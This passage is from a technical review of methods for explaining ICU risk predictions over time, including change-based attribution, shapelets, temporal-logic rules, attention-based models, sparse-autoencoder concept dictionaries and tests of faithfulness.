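DeltaSHAP took 0.02 seconds per explanation in the main comparison and 0.05 seconds in a second table with the same settings. FIT took 0.12 seconds and WinIT 0.30, not counting the time to train their generator. All three are fast enough for a risk that updates every five minutes, so direction is a better reason than speed to prefer DeltaSHAP to the two older methods.

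### Slow trends and the moving window

Suppose a model uses only the current pressure and adds 2.5 percentage points of risk for every mmHg that it falls. Over one hour, the pressure falls from 76 to 64, one mmHg every five minutes, and the risk rises from 10 to 40 percent, where the alarm sounds. DeltaSHAP then attributes 2.5 points to pressure, as it did in each of the previous eleven explanations. The nurse reads an explanation that omits the other 27.5 points. Like FIT, DeltaSHAP also attributes nothing to a midnight drop in pressure that raises the risk only at 02:00. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss delayed effects.

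There is also a mismatch between the change that DeltaSHAP explains and the one on the screen. The displayed change is

$$f(X_{T-W+1:T}) - f(X_{T-W:T-1}),$$

and the second window starts one step earlier than the one in DeltaSHAP's comparison. In the example, the screen might have shown 18 percent at 02:10 and 35 percent at 02:15. Staff see a rise of 17 points, while the scores add up to 15. The other two points arise because the oldest readings have left the window and all the rest have become one step older. Usually this will be a small discrepancy, but the two changes can even have opposite signs. When an episode of very low pressure drops out of the window, the displayed risk may fall while DeltaSHAP's scores add up to a rise.

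### Explaining the displayed change

*Delta-XAI*, from the same group, corrects the mismatch by treating the difference between two real predictions as a model in its own right. Existing explanation methods can then score the readings in both windows, and Kim and colleagues adapted 14 of them. For some methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline, one can simply subtract the earlier explanation from the later one. If $\phi^{(1)}$ and $\phi^{(2)}$ are a reading's scores in the two explanations, the displayed change equals

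$$\sum_{\text{new}}\phi^{(2)} \;+\; \sum_{\text{shared}}\bigl(\phi^{(2)}-\phi^{(1)}\bigr) \;-\; \sum_{\text{dropped}}\phi^{(1)}.$$

The middle sum contains the delayed effects. If the midnight drop in pressure scored 0 points at 01:55 and 12 at 02:00, it is assigned 12 points of the change. The last sum covers readings that have left the window. Subtraction does not work for every method. On a removal test, Dynamask scored 0.14 when Kim and colleagues subtracted its two explanations and 11.72 when they fitted it directly to the difference.

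Even where subtraction is valid, the result can be confusing. Suppose a model uses only the current pressure, and a patient's pressure stays at 64. At 02:10, the 02:10 reading has a score of 14. At 02:15, the new reading has a score of 14 and the old one has a score of 0. Subtraction therefore gives +14 to the new reading and −14 to the old one, although neither the patient nor the risk has changed. Adding up the scores for each variable cancels these changes but loses the timing. The same subtraction could be applied to scores for longer stretches, such as the Shapley values that *DynSurvX* (2026), which explains survival predictions, gives to whole intervals of each variable's history.

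Kim and colleagues' own method, SWING, avoids the problem differently. It builds on Integrated Gradients, which moves in small steps from a baseline input to the real one. At each step, it multiplies the model's sensitivity to a reading by the change in that reading, and it adds up the results over all the steps. The usual baseline is all zeros, so the inputs along the way may not resemble any real patient. SWING instead starts from slightly earlier windows of the same patient's data and moves through the real windows in between. A pressure that stays constant gets a score of zero. The scores add up to the displayed change and show whether each reading raised or lowered the risk, and one explanation takes 0.35 seconds. But SWING needs the model's gradients, so it can't explain boosted trees, whereas DeltaSHAP needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

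On MIMIC-III, removing the 50 readings that SWING ranked highest changed the output by 23.9 (values multiplied by 1,000), compared with 19.6 for WinIT and 13.4 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. The comparison did not include DeltaSHAP, so it is unclear which of the group's two methods is better.

SWING did less well in an outside test in *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues, 2026), which applied its own version of the method to simulated temperature sensors in a data centre. The test hid the top-ranked readings and measured how much the gap between two successive scores shrank. On average, the gap shrank by 0.026 with Kernel SHAP's ranking and grew by 0.015 with SWING's. The test covered 50 windows and one trained model, and it replaced hidden readings with averages, whereas Kim and colleagues used the last known values. This is weak evidence against SWING in intensive care,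 but it shows that the method's lead may not carry over to other data and tests.

### Changed since when?

DeltaSHAP always compares with the previous time step, and most of the SWING tests do the same, but a doctor may have last seen the patient hours ago. Hardt and colleagues instead start the comparison at the doctor's last visit. Their version of Integrated Gradients uses a baseline in which the measured values have not changed since then. If a patient's temperature was 99, 100.1, 100.2 and 100.9 °F at hourly checks from noon, and the doctor last visited at 13:30, the baseline is 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1. The baseline keeps the original measurement times, so the mere fact that someone ordered a test cannot explain the rise in risk.

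This choice largely solves the slow-trend problem. For the patient whose pressure drifted from 76 to 64, a comparison with an hour earlier attributes the full 30 points to pressure.

To test the idea, Hardt and colleagues asked an ICU doctor and two medical students to judge the explanations for 40 alerts. The raters saw the patient's chart up to 12 hours after admission and decided which later results pointed to deterioration. On average, they judged that 57 percent of the method's three top-ranked results did, compared with 24 percent of random recent results. For results chosen by simple statistics on how strongly each value is associated with death, the figure was 52 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. The study measured whether the explanations were plausible. It cannot show whether they were faithful to the model behind the alert, because they came from a different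 model. It also covered only rises in risk, not recovery.

A longer interval has another advantage, because a change over five minutes may be noise in the model. *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (2025) measures how much risk scores vary within ten minutes, a span over which the clinicians it consulted considered abrupt swings implausible. DeltaSHAP would divide such a swing among the newest readings as neatly as a real deterioration. Hardt and colleagues reduced the noise for one of their methods by adding a penalty during training,

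$$\eta\sum_t (p_t - p_{t-1})^2,$$

which discourages jumps between successive risks $p_t$. With $\eta = 0.005$, the example patient's risk curve became much smoother and kept its shape. Too strong a penalty could delay the response to a sudden collapse.

A system can also update its explanation only when needed. Rajkumar and colleagues computed a new explanation when the score departed from its recent average, when the inputs shifted unusually or when the last explanation was too old. On their temperature data, this happened at about 8 percent of time steps, and 12 of 13 fault periods received at least one new explanation. Between updates, the display kept the last explanation and labelled it as earlier context. That label would matter at the bedside, because an explanation of the rise at 02:15 does not explain a fall at 02:40.

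## Fourth view: explain with patterns, rules or a readable model

A doctor handing over a patient might describe "shock on rising vasopressors" (drugs such as noradrenaline that raise blood pressure). The phrase covers hours of readings from several signals. None of the methods described so far would produce it, because they score single readings, stretches of one signal or recent changes. According to the fourth view, explanations should describe episodes, because clinicians think in episodes, and even accurate scores don't do this. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores for separate readings show which inputs matter but not which clinical concepts the model uses. A named pattern can also recur across patients, so clinicians don't have to interpret it afresh each time, as they do with a list of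 scores.

Some researchers describe signals with rules and typical shapes. Others build models whose workings people can read, or search inside trained models for recognisable patterns.

### What a rule over time has to express

Many bedside rules ignore time. *Understanding the complexity of sepsis mortality prediction via rule discovery and analysis* uses quick SOFA, a short screening score for suspected infection, as an example of an if-then rule. A patient gets the full three points if the systolic pressure is at most 100, the breathing rate is at least 22 and the coma score is below 15. The result is the same whether the pressure dipped to 95 for a minute or stayed there all night. A rule for monitoring data has to express duration (pressure below 65 mmHg for half an hour), order (pressure fell after the sedative) and trend (pressure fell by 7 mmHg in ten minutes).

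A fairly small set of relations can describe the order of events. *Temporal Design Patterns for Digital Phenotype Cohort Selection in Critical Care*, a review of how researchers define groups of ICU patients, found that every time relation in those definitions matched one of 13 described by the computer scientist James Allen. These are the possible relations between two intervals, such as one coming before the other or overlapping it. Some definitions also needed a calculation at each moment before the rule could apply, as trends usually do.

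A rule used at the bedside must also work without later data. *Dissecting contributions of individual systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria* describes an earlier ICU algorithm for body-wide inflammation that used future values to decide whether a criterion was met at a given time. The researchers rewrote it to use only past values. Their version also accounts for treatment when checking for a fast heart rate or fast breathing, because some circulation drugs affect heart rate and a ventilator affects breathing.

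### Shapelets

A shapelet is a short stretch of signal whose shape helps to tell two groups apart, such as patients with and without sepsis. To compare a shapelet $s$ of $l$ readings with a patient's signal $x$, a program slides it along the signal and keeps the closest match:

$$d(x,s)=\min_{t}\sum_{j=1}^{l}\bigl(x_{t+j-1}-s_j\bigr)^2.$$

Suppose the shapelet is a fall in arterial pressure, 70, 64, 58, and the patient's pressures are 71, 70, 69, 65, 58, 58. The four possible positions give distances of 158, 74, 2 and 61. The smallest is 2, so $d$ is 2 and the match begins at the third reading. *Matrix Profile-Based Interpretable Time Series Classifier* defines a shapelet as the stretch for which a cut-off on this distance best separates the groups.

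The program tries every position, so it still matches the same fall if it happens five minutes earlier. An Anchors-style rule about fixed time steps would miss it. But a fall from 90 to 78, which is just as steep, has a distance of 1,200 from this shapelet. Subtracting each stretch's own average before comparing would fix that, but the comparison would then ignore how low the pressure is.

The search produces a very large number of candidates. A week of five-minute readings contains 2,005 one-hour stretches for one variable and one patient, and some will be associated with sepsis by chance. *Enhancing statistical power in temporal biomarker discovery through representative shapelet mining* (Gumbsch and colleagues, 2020) introduced S5M, which tests for statistical significance while discarding shapelets that are too similar to others. On heart rate, breathing rate and systolic pressure from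 MIMIC-III, S5M found a more varied set of shapelets associated with sepsis than a procedure that did the two tasks separately, and the associations were stronger on average.

These shapelets describe how patients with sepsis differ from others, but they explain a prediction only if the model uses them. *SHIP* (2025) meets this condition for a narrower problem, recognising when a ventilator is out of step with a patient's breathing. Its classifications depend mainly on the distance to a known pattern for each type of mismatch, so staff can lay the pattern over the patient's trace and see how well it fits. Ventilator traces suit this approach because they are dense and regular, whereas a lactate result every few hours leaves few points to compare with a pattern.

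### Rules in temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for statements about signals. *A Logic-Based Learning Approach to Explore Diabetes Patient Behaviors* (2019) uses it for rules such as "glucose always stays between 70 and 180". The main operators are "always" ($\Box$), "eventually" ($\Diamond$) and "until", each with an optional time limit. With times in minutes and MAP for mean arterial pressure, one can write

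$$\Box_{[0,30]}(\mathrm{MAP}<65), \qquad \Diamond_{[0,60]}\bigl(\mathrm{MAP}<65 \,\wedge\, \Diamond_{[0,120]}(\mathrm{lactate}>2)\bigr).$$

The formula on the left requires the pressure to stay below 65 for half an hour. The one on the right requires the pressure to be low at some point within an hour, and lactate to be raised at that point or within the next two hours. Both formulas cover the time from their starting point onward, so a live system has to apply them to a period that has already ended.

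A formula also has a *robustness*, the margin by which it holds or fails. For the formula "pressure always at least 65" and readings of 71, 69 and 66, the robustness is 1, because the lowest reading is 1 above the limit. If the next reading is 64, the robustness becomes −1. A shrinking margin shows that a patient is approaching a violation.

Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics*, built a classifier on this idea. It describes each signal by how well the signal matches a set of formulas, and presents each prediction with the formulas that mattered most. A later version, *Guided by Stars* (2025), also simplifies the chosen formulas and adjusts their thresholds to make them readable.

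Studies of sepsis have mostly used simpler rules about the order of events. In *Reinforcement Logic Rule Learning for Temporal Point Processes* (2023), a program learned weighted rules from data on MIMIC-III patients with sepsis, and doctors judged most of these rules clinically meaningful and consistent with how sepsis develops. *Unveiling Latent Causal Rules* (2024) applied a related method to 4,074 patients with sepsis, using low urine output as the warning sign of septic shock. The method estimates which rules most probably account for an event in a particular patient, so it can give local as well as global explanations.

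Other learned rules have fared worse. *Interpretable Hybrid-Rule Temporal Point Processes* (2025) includes a table of 20 rules that relate two abnormal values by "before", "after" or "equal", and marks nine as incorrect. One of the nine pairs high bilirubin with a low temperature at the same time. Such rules are easy to read, which makes the bad ones easy to spot. But they reduce each signal to "high" or "low" and keep only the order, so they lose duration and trend. The doctors' reviews also measured plausibility, not faithfulness.

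### Counterfactual signals

CoMTE, from *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (2020), replaces whole signals. This avoids the sudden jump that would appear if it changed a single pressure reading, as a counterfactual for a table might. It looks for a training case with a different predicted outcome and copies as few of that case's signals as it needs to change the prediction. An explanation might be that the alarm would not have sounded if this patient's arterial pressure had followed the course of another patient's. Finding the best replacement is computationally intractable in general, so CoMTE uses a heuristic that gives good but not always optimal answers.

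Each replacement signal is realistic because it comes from a real case, but it can still conflict with the treatments in the rest of the record, just as a single changed reading can.

Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this objection in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*. Existing methods look for the smallest change that flips a prediction, but treatment unfolds over time and has to be medically possible. They also found that small random disturbances in the signal greatly changed the counterfactuals produced by several leading methods. Since every monitor has some measurement noise, two nearly identical nights could receive quite different explanations.

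In *GenFacts*, Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) tried to make counterfactuals more realistic by generating them with a network that has learned what typical signals look like. This improved plausibility by 18.7 percent over earlier methods on handwriting and radar recordings of gestures. Unlike ICU signals, these data don't raise the question of which treatment would produce the altered signal.

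Counterfactuals may be more useful for measuring how close a patient is to an alarm than for suggesting what to do. *Temporal Sepsis Modeling* (2026) computes the smallest change that would reverse a sepsis prediction and proposes tracking its size over time to see when a patient approaches or crosses the model's boundary. This distance could be informative even if the altered patient is not entirely realistic.

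### RETAIN and the dispute over attention

Another approach is to design the model so that people can trace how it reached a prediction. RETAIN, which Choi and colleagues published in 2016 for sequences of medical visits, does this with *attention*, a set of weights, computed by the network for each case, that determine how much each part of the input counts.

RETAIN has two levels of attention. Two recurrent networks read the record backwards from the latest step. One gives each time step $j$ a single weight $\alpha_j$, and these weights add up to 1. The other gives each step a list of weights $\beta_j$, which scale the variables' contributions at that step. If $x_j$ contains the values at step $j$ and the matrix $E$ turns them into an internal code, the model computes

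$$c=\sum_j \alpha_j\,\bigl(\beta_j \odot E x_j\bigr),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. A final linear formula with weights $w$ turns $c$ into a score for the risk. One can therefore write the contribution of variable $d$ at step $j$ as

$$\alpha_j\, w^{\top}(\beta_j \odot E_d)\,x_{j,d},$$

where $E_d$ is the column of $E$ for that variable. These contributions add up to the model's score apart from a constant. But the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also depend on the readings. A low pressure at midnight could matter mainly because it makes the network pay more attention to a later lactate, and the formula would then credit the lactate.

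Researchers working on text have disagreed about whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that it usually does not, because attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of importance and very different weights could produce almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so swapping in different weights afterwards does not test the trained model. They added that a second explanation does not make the first one wrong. Much of the disagreement is about whether an explanation has to be the only one that fits. A nurse who acts on an explanation would at least want to know that the highlighted readings affected the prediction.

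Attention weights are also hard to interpret for signals because many networks mix information from different time steps before they apply attention. A high weight on 02:10 may therefore reflect information carried forward from midnight. RETAIN largely avoids this problem because it applies its weights directly to an encoding of each step's own values.

The experiments in *TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, January 2026) support the sceptics. On four artificial tasks with known answers, tracing a transformer's attention back to the input found the important time points no better than random scores, with an AUPRC within 0.01 of chance on each. Multiplying the attention weights by the model's sensitivity to them raised the AUPRC to between 0.54 and 0.67. The weights therefore contained some information, but they were not an explanation by themselves. On ICU records, however, Yeo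 and colleagues found raw attention clearly better than random.

### GARLIC

*GARLIC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) uses attention in a model for irregular ICU records. It first fills each gap with a value that drifts from the last measurement towards the average as time passes:

$$\hat x = \gamma\,x_{\text{last}} + (1-\gamma)\,\bar x,\qquad \gamma=\exp\bigl(-\max(0,\,w\Delta+b)\bigr),$$

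where $\Delta$ is the time since the last measurement and the model learns $w$ and $b$ for each signal. It also records which values are real. Next, it combines each signal's recent past and passes information between signals along a learned network of connections, which shows, for example, whether the model uses heart rate when it interprets blood pressure. It then weights the signals at each time step, runs a recurrent network over the result and weights the time steps.

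To explain a prediction, the program multiplies these weights back to the input. It divides any credit for a filled-in value equally among all the real measurements of that signal, so a lactate result from 06:00 can receive credit for a value filled in at 03:00. The calculation also skips the recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, so it may assign some credit too late in the record.

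GARLIC predicted better than 15 other networks on three public ICU datasets. Its AUROC for death in hospital on MIMIC-III was 0.901, compared with 0.892 for the next best and 0.824 for RETAIN. The comparison did not include boosted trees, which often do as well as networks on ICU data. To check the explanations, Wang and colleagues kept only half of each patient's readings and retrained the model from scratch. The table shows the AUROC on two of the datasets.

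| Readings kept | RETAIN, death | GARLIC, death | RETAIN, sepsis | GARLIC, sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.831 | 0.864 | 0.781 | 0.910 |
| Highest-ranked half | 0.770 | 0.856 | 0.747 | 0.880 |
| Random half | 0.729 | 0.747 | 0.691 | 0.847 |
| Lowest-ranked half | 0.762 | 0.711 | 0.733 | 0.825 |

GARLIC's ranking works as it should. RETAIN's ranking is poor, even though the model's main attraction is that people can read it. The half that RETAIN ranks lower is almost as useful as the half it ranks higher, and more useful than a random half.

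One weakness of this test is that the rankings come from a model that has seen the whole record, so the pattern of which readings remain may itself give the retrained model information about the outcome. Wang and colleagues also set generous limits for calling two results equivalent. On the sepsis data, the AUPRC fell from 0.553 with all readings to 0.482 with the highest-ranked half, and they still counted this as equivalent.

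The connections GARLIC learned between signals have been checked only by AI systems standing in for experts, and according to the paper, doctors still need to review them. GARLIC also doesn't yet support streaming data or very long stays.

### TimeSliver

TimeSliver makes the last part of the model simple enough to take apart. It cuts the signal into short overlapping segments and describes each one in two ways. A list $Q_k$ contains features that the network learns for segment $k$. A second list, $Z_k$, records how often each variable falls into each of several value bands, so a segment of ten pressures with seven in the lowest band gets 0.7 for that band. The model multiplies the two lists, adds up the results over all segments and applies a linear formula:

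$$\hat y = b + \sum_k \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,Z_{ki}\,Q_{kj}.$$

Each segment has its own term in the sum, so one could calculate exactly how much it adds to or subtracts from the output. Pandey and colleagues separate positive from negative contributions and rescale them to keep large values from dominating, so their published scores no longer add up to the output.

On the four artificial tasks, TimeSliver's AUPRC for finding the important time points was between 0.94 and 0.99, against 0.67 to 0.96 for the best competing method. Its lead was much smaller on brain recordings from 20 healthy sleepers, where the task was to recognise sleep stages. Pandey and colleagues retrained models on only the highest-ranked time points, up to a fifth of the recording. Average accuracy was about 73 percent with TimeSliver's ranking, 71 percent with that of Integrated Gradients and 47 percent with a random one.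 TimeSliver's own predictions had a mean accuracy of 75.6 percent over 26 public datasets, against 74.3 percent for the best alternatives.

Pandey and colleagues did not test the method on ICU data, and it has no special way of handling missing values. Its scores add up the contributions of all variables at each time point, so a nurse would learn that something around midnight raised the risk but not whether it was the pressure or the lactate.

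### A dictionary of patterns inside a trained model

Hospitals may not want to replace a model that already works. Yeo and colleagues' method, published in November 2026, searches for patterns inside a finished model and leaves the model unchanged. It is a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to describe another network's internal numbers as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary. The Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder works as follows:

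1. Run the finished model on 48 hours of data and collect the internal numbers that it computes for each measurement.
2. Learn a dictionary of 1,280 entries from which a program can approximately reconstruct those numbers. In the reconstruction, each entry uses at most three variables.
3. For each patient, place up to four time windows per entry where the entry is most active, and keep the 128 strongest windows.
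4. Train a small additional network, the selector, to find the windows that are enough to reproduce the model's prediction.
5. Ask a language model to name each entry after showing it the variables and example patients.

A window has a centre $\mu$ and a width $\sigma$, and the weight of hour $t$ is

$$g(t)=\exp\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

If a window is centred at hour 24 and has a width of 3 hours, hour 24 has a weight of 1, hour 27 a weight of 0.61 and hour 30 a weight of 0.14. Each entry uses the same variables for all patients, but the timing of its windows varies between patients. An entry for worsening kidney function could appear on the first evening for one patient and the second morning for another.

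In the main dictionary, 479 entries were active in more than 1 percent of patients. One combined slow refilling of the small blood vessels with raised lactate and a vasopressor, which is close to the doctor's "shock on rising vasopressors". The odds of death were 6.6 times as high when it was active. Other entries had odder combinations, such as one for severe acidosis that included a type of insulin, perhaps because many of the patients had diabetes. An entry for stable circulation included a heart-failure marker that nobody had measured in any of the example patients.

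The selected entries influence the prediction. When Yeo and colleagues removed the 26 entries that the selector ranked highest, the predicted risk moved by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 10 points when they removed 26 of the selected entries at random. The method worked poorly on one of the five models they tried, a model whose design blurs the differences between variables.

Their experiments also show a tension between readability and faithfulness. They measured faithfulness by how much the predicted risk changed when they replaced the highest-ranked readings with nearby values from the same patient. Removing the time windows hardly changed the result (0.145 instead of 0.149), so the windows mainly help the reader. Training also rewards entries for keeping to one organ system. Removing that reward improved the result to 0.184, but the share of entries with at least two variables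 from the same system fell from 92 to 37 percent.

### Ratings, retraining and the effect of the labels

Four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, rated 30 of the labels from 1 to 5. Their mean ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, and nobody gave a 1. Agreement on individual labels was only fair. Complaints often concerned labels that were too specific, such as "cardiogenic shock" for an entry whose variables could not distinguish it from other kinds of shock. The clinicians saw the same example patients as the language model, so they could judge whether the name fitted the examples but not whether the model used the concept in that sense.

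The same clinicians compared two written explanations for each of 50 patients. A language model wrote one from the autoencoder's top five entries and the other from the 75 readings that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. By majority vote, the clinicians preferred the autoencoder's version for its clinical concepts in 39 cases and the other version in 4. For usefulness in deciding what to do next, they preferred the autoencoder's version in 23 cases and the other in 9. For faithfulness, which meant only that the text matched the list it was based on, they preferred each version in 4 cases and tied in 42. The clinicians agreed little on individual cases, partly because some declared ties far more often than others.

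A dictionary is less useful as a shared vocabulary if it changes whenever someone retrains it. Yeo and colleagues trained theirs three times with different random starting points and paired up the most similar entries. In 77 percent of pairs, at least two of the three main variables were the same, compared with 1 percent for random pairs. The paired entries were less similar in when and for whom they were active, with a correlation of 0.41 for how strongly they responded to the same patients. Different prediction models also produced similar groups of variables, but which ones mattered varied much more between models. The groups may therefore reflect patterns in the patient data more than how a particular model makes its predictions.

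Most of the advantage in the written explanations came from the labels. Yeo and colleagues repeated the comparison with another language model as the judge and varied the input to the model that wrote the explanations. The table shows which version the judge preferred for its clinical concepts.

| Autoencoder version | Integrated Gradients version | Autoencoder preferred | Integrated Gradients preferred | Ties |
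|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries with labels | Single readings | 33 | 15 | 2 |
| Entries without labels | Single readings | 24 | 23 | 3 |
| Entries with labels | Readings that a language model had first grouped into concepts | 11 | 39 | 0 |

Without labels, the autoencoder did as well as a plain list of readings. When a language model first grouped and named the readings from Integrated Gradients, that version won easily. Much of what readers liked therefore came from the language model's ability to turn data into clinical prose, which it can do for almost any attribution. One advantage of the autoencoder's labels is that they stay the same from patient to patient, so clinicians can check them in advance, whereas a new summary needs checking every time.

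Fluent wording can also hide that an explanation is unfaithful to the prediction model. The writing model received the patient's full 48-hour table along with the entries, so it could mention any abnormal value, including ones the prediction model had ignored. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with strong medical knowledge can write a convincing explanation from any source.

The method is also not ready for live monitoring. It explains one prediction from a fixed 48-hour grid, and Yeo and colleagues have not tested it on longer or growing records. The network that places the windows uses data from before and after each point. If it ran again every hour, new data could move a window that staff had already seen. An episode first shown as starting at midnight might later be shown as starting at 10 p.m.

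## Can an explanation over time be checked?

A hospital should check whether explanations are faithful before displaying them next to its alarms. For real patients, this can't be checked directly, because nobody knows in advance which readings a network relied on. Researchers therefore mostly test faithfulness indirectly, by removing the readings that an explanation ranks highest and measuring how far the prediction moves. WinIT, DeltaSHAP, SWING and the temporal autoencoder were all reported to outperform other methods on some version of this test.

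### The removal test

In a simple version, a program replaces the top 50 readings of each patient and averages the change in risk over $N$ patients:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|f(X_n)-f(\tilde X_n)\bigr|,$$

where $\tilde X_n$ is the altered record. A larger change counts in favour of the explanation, and a random ranking serves as the control. Some researchers also run the test in reverse. They keep only the top-ranked readings, and the prediction should then hardly move.

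Autocorrelation spoils this in two ways. Suppose a model relies mainly on the latest arterial pressure, the last three readings are 66, 65 and 64, and the predicted risk is 40 percent. An explanation correctly ranks the 64 first. With invented risks, the test might come out like this:

| Replacement for the 64 | Pressures that the model receives | New risk | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| previous reading | 66, 65, 65 | 38% | 2 |
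| average over all patients | 66, 65, 80 | 12% | 28 |
| zero | 66, 65, 0 | 97% | 57 |

The explanation is equally correct in all three rows. It scores badly in the first row because the neighbouring reading carries nearly the same information as the one the program removed. It scores well in the other two, but there the model receives a pressure that jumps by 15 mmHg in five minutes or drops to zero. Its training data contained few or no such records, so the change in risk may reflect the unusual input more than the importance of the reading.

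Retraining the model on the altered records, as Wang and colleagues did for GARLIC, avoids the strange inputs. But retraining produces a different model, which may rely on different readings than the model used at the bedside.

### A reading that matters only in the formula

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a preprint from July 2026, traces the same trouble to the attribution methods themselves. Its central example can be reduced to two pressure readings. Suppose the pressure is always the same at two successive steps, as it would be after forward filling, and the model computes

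$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_2+0.5\,(x_2-x_1).$$

With both pressures at 2 (in rescaled units), the output is 2. If a program sets $x_1$ to 0, the output rises to 3, so the earlier reading looks important. On real signals, however, the bracket is always zero, so $x_1$ has no effect and the model behaves exactly like $f=x_2$. SHAP with a baseline of zeros would still give +3 to the later reading and −1 to the earlier one.

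The preprint sets two requirements for a faithful explanation. Models that agree on every realistic record must receive the same explanation, and a reading must score zero if it adds no information about the output once the other readings are known. The preprint tests eleven methods on three small models and checks the score each method gives the earlier reading $x_1$. In the first two models, the later reading $x_2$ follows $x_1$ with some random variation. In the third, $x_1$ determines $x_2$ exactly.

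| Methods | Model uses only $x_2$ | Model uses both readings | $x_1$ cancels out on real signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, TimeSHAP | correct | correct | false credit |
| ShapTime, TS-MULE | false credit | correct | false credit |
| Gradient, Integrated Gradients, Temporal Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad | correct | correct | false credit |
| FIT, WinIT | correct | no credit | correct |
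| Dynamask | correct | correct, with a score of 0.01 | correct |

ShapTime and TS-MULE adapt SHAP and LIME to time series, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. FIT and WinIT fail to identify a reading that the model uses, whereas the other methods mark an unused reading as important.

Dynamask is the only method without an error, but it barely passed the second model, with a score of 0.01. TS-MULE also scored 0.01, on the first model, where the preprint counted it as false credit. With a slightly higher threshold, Dynamask would fail the second model and TS-MULE would pass the first.

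The theory and the experiment don't quite match either. The preprint argues that SHAP must give $x_1$ false credit in the first model, however it fills in absent inputs, but Kernel SHAP gave it 0.00 in the experiment. That result is correct for the version of SHAP that treats inputs as independent, which gives no credit to an input that a linear model ignores. The argument holds for the version that averages over matching patients, which also splits the credit between two copies of a lactate result.

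The argument is stronger against scores based on one reading alone. For example, two models could output $x_2$ and $x_2-2x_1$, where $x_2$ equals $x_1$ plus noise. If we know only that $x_1$ is one unit higher, the expected output is one unit higher in the first model and one unit lower in the second. A score based on the size of this change is therefore the same for a model that does not use $x_1$ and one that depends on it heavily.

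### Should an explanation describe the formula or the behaviour?

One can reply that giving credit to $x_1$ in the third model is no mistake, because the formula contains $x_1$ and an explanation may rightly describe the formula as well as its behaviour on real data. The difference matters in practice once the two pressures differ. If a hospital installs monitors that send fresh readings instead of copies, and the pressure falls from 2 to 1 between the steps, the simple model returns 1 and the other returns 0.5. Under the preprint's first requirement, both models would have received the same explanation before the change.

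The better answer depends on who is asking. An engineer about to move the model to another hospital needs to know about the hidden sensitivity. That sensitivity would only distract a nurse who wants to know why today's alarm sounded, because it played no part in the alarm.

The preprint proposes checking an explanation on real data by changing a reading that the explanation marks as irrelevant, holding the rest of the window fixed, and seeing whether the forecast stays the same. In the third model, this change moves the output from 2 to 3. The check would therefore support the formula and reject the explanation that the preprint presents as correct.

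The second requirement also has a problem when readings are exact copies. Once $x_1$ is known, $x_2$ adds no information, and vice versa, so the requirement, read strictly, gives both a score of zero even though the output plainly depends on the pressure. The 24 forward-filled cells of a single lactate test would all score zero for the same reason. Scoring the copies as one unit would solve this, which is a good argument for time windows, at least where the record contains exact copies.

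The preprint offers no method that meets both requirements and calls finding one the central open problem. The second requirement is especially hard to meet in intensive care, because on Yadav and Subbian's grid each reading would have to be judged in light of 465,695 others. The preprint's experiments are very small, with one variable, two time steps and scores averaged over many cases. They show that the failures can happen, but not how often they do in a network trained on patient data.

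### Planted signals and the right time with the wrong variable

Researchers who generate their own data know which readings a correct explanation should identify. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) did this in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. Each case had 50 variables and 50 time steps, with a background generated by one of seven random processes, some of them strongly autocorrelated. The researchers added a constant to a chosen block of readings in one class of cases and subtracted it in the other. Depending on the layout, the block could sit in the middle of the record, move from case to case, or cover only a few time steps or a few variables. They combined ten layouts with the seven backgrounds to make 70 datasets.

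They applied ten general explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and sampled Shapley values, to four types of network. They reported results only for networks that classified more than 95 percent of cases correctly. Because they knew how the background was generated, they could replace a removed reading with a fresh draw from the same process, which nobody can do with blood pressure.

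Many methods found the right times but not the right variables. If a time step was important, they highlighted almost every variable at that step. In an ICU, such an explanation would correctly highlight 02:10 but mark sodium and temperature as important along with the pressure. The rankings were often close to random. For ordinary recurrent networks, removing the top-ranked readings had about the same effect as removing readings at random.

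The study also contains direct evidence against relying on the removal test alone. Ismail and colleagues knew where the signal was, so they could compare each method's effect on accuracy with how well it found the signal. In most cases, the methods that caused the steepest drop in accuracy were the worst at finding the planted readings, with the lowest precision and recall.

The same methods worked much better when a network for images processed the whole grid as a picture, or when the series had only one variable. Ismail and colleagues concluded that the methods confuse the two axes when time and variables are both present, though they could not say exactly why. They proposed a two-step rescaling that works on top of any attribution method:

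1. Hide all variables at one time step, recompute the explanation and add up how much all the scores change. This total is the relevance of the time step.
2. For each time step whose relevance exceeds a threshold, hide one variable at a time and add up the changes in the same way.
3. Multiply the two totals to obtain the final score of each reading.

With a convolutional network and plain gradients, rescaling raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 for a block in the middle of the record and from 0.225 to 0.335 for a moving block. The gains are clear, but the results are still poor. Rescaling did not help SmoothGrad, and it takes a lot of computation. On Yadav and Subbian's grid, a program would have to recompute the explanation 2,016 times, plus 231 times for every step above the threshold.

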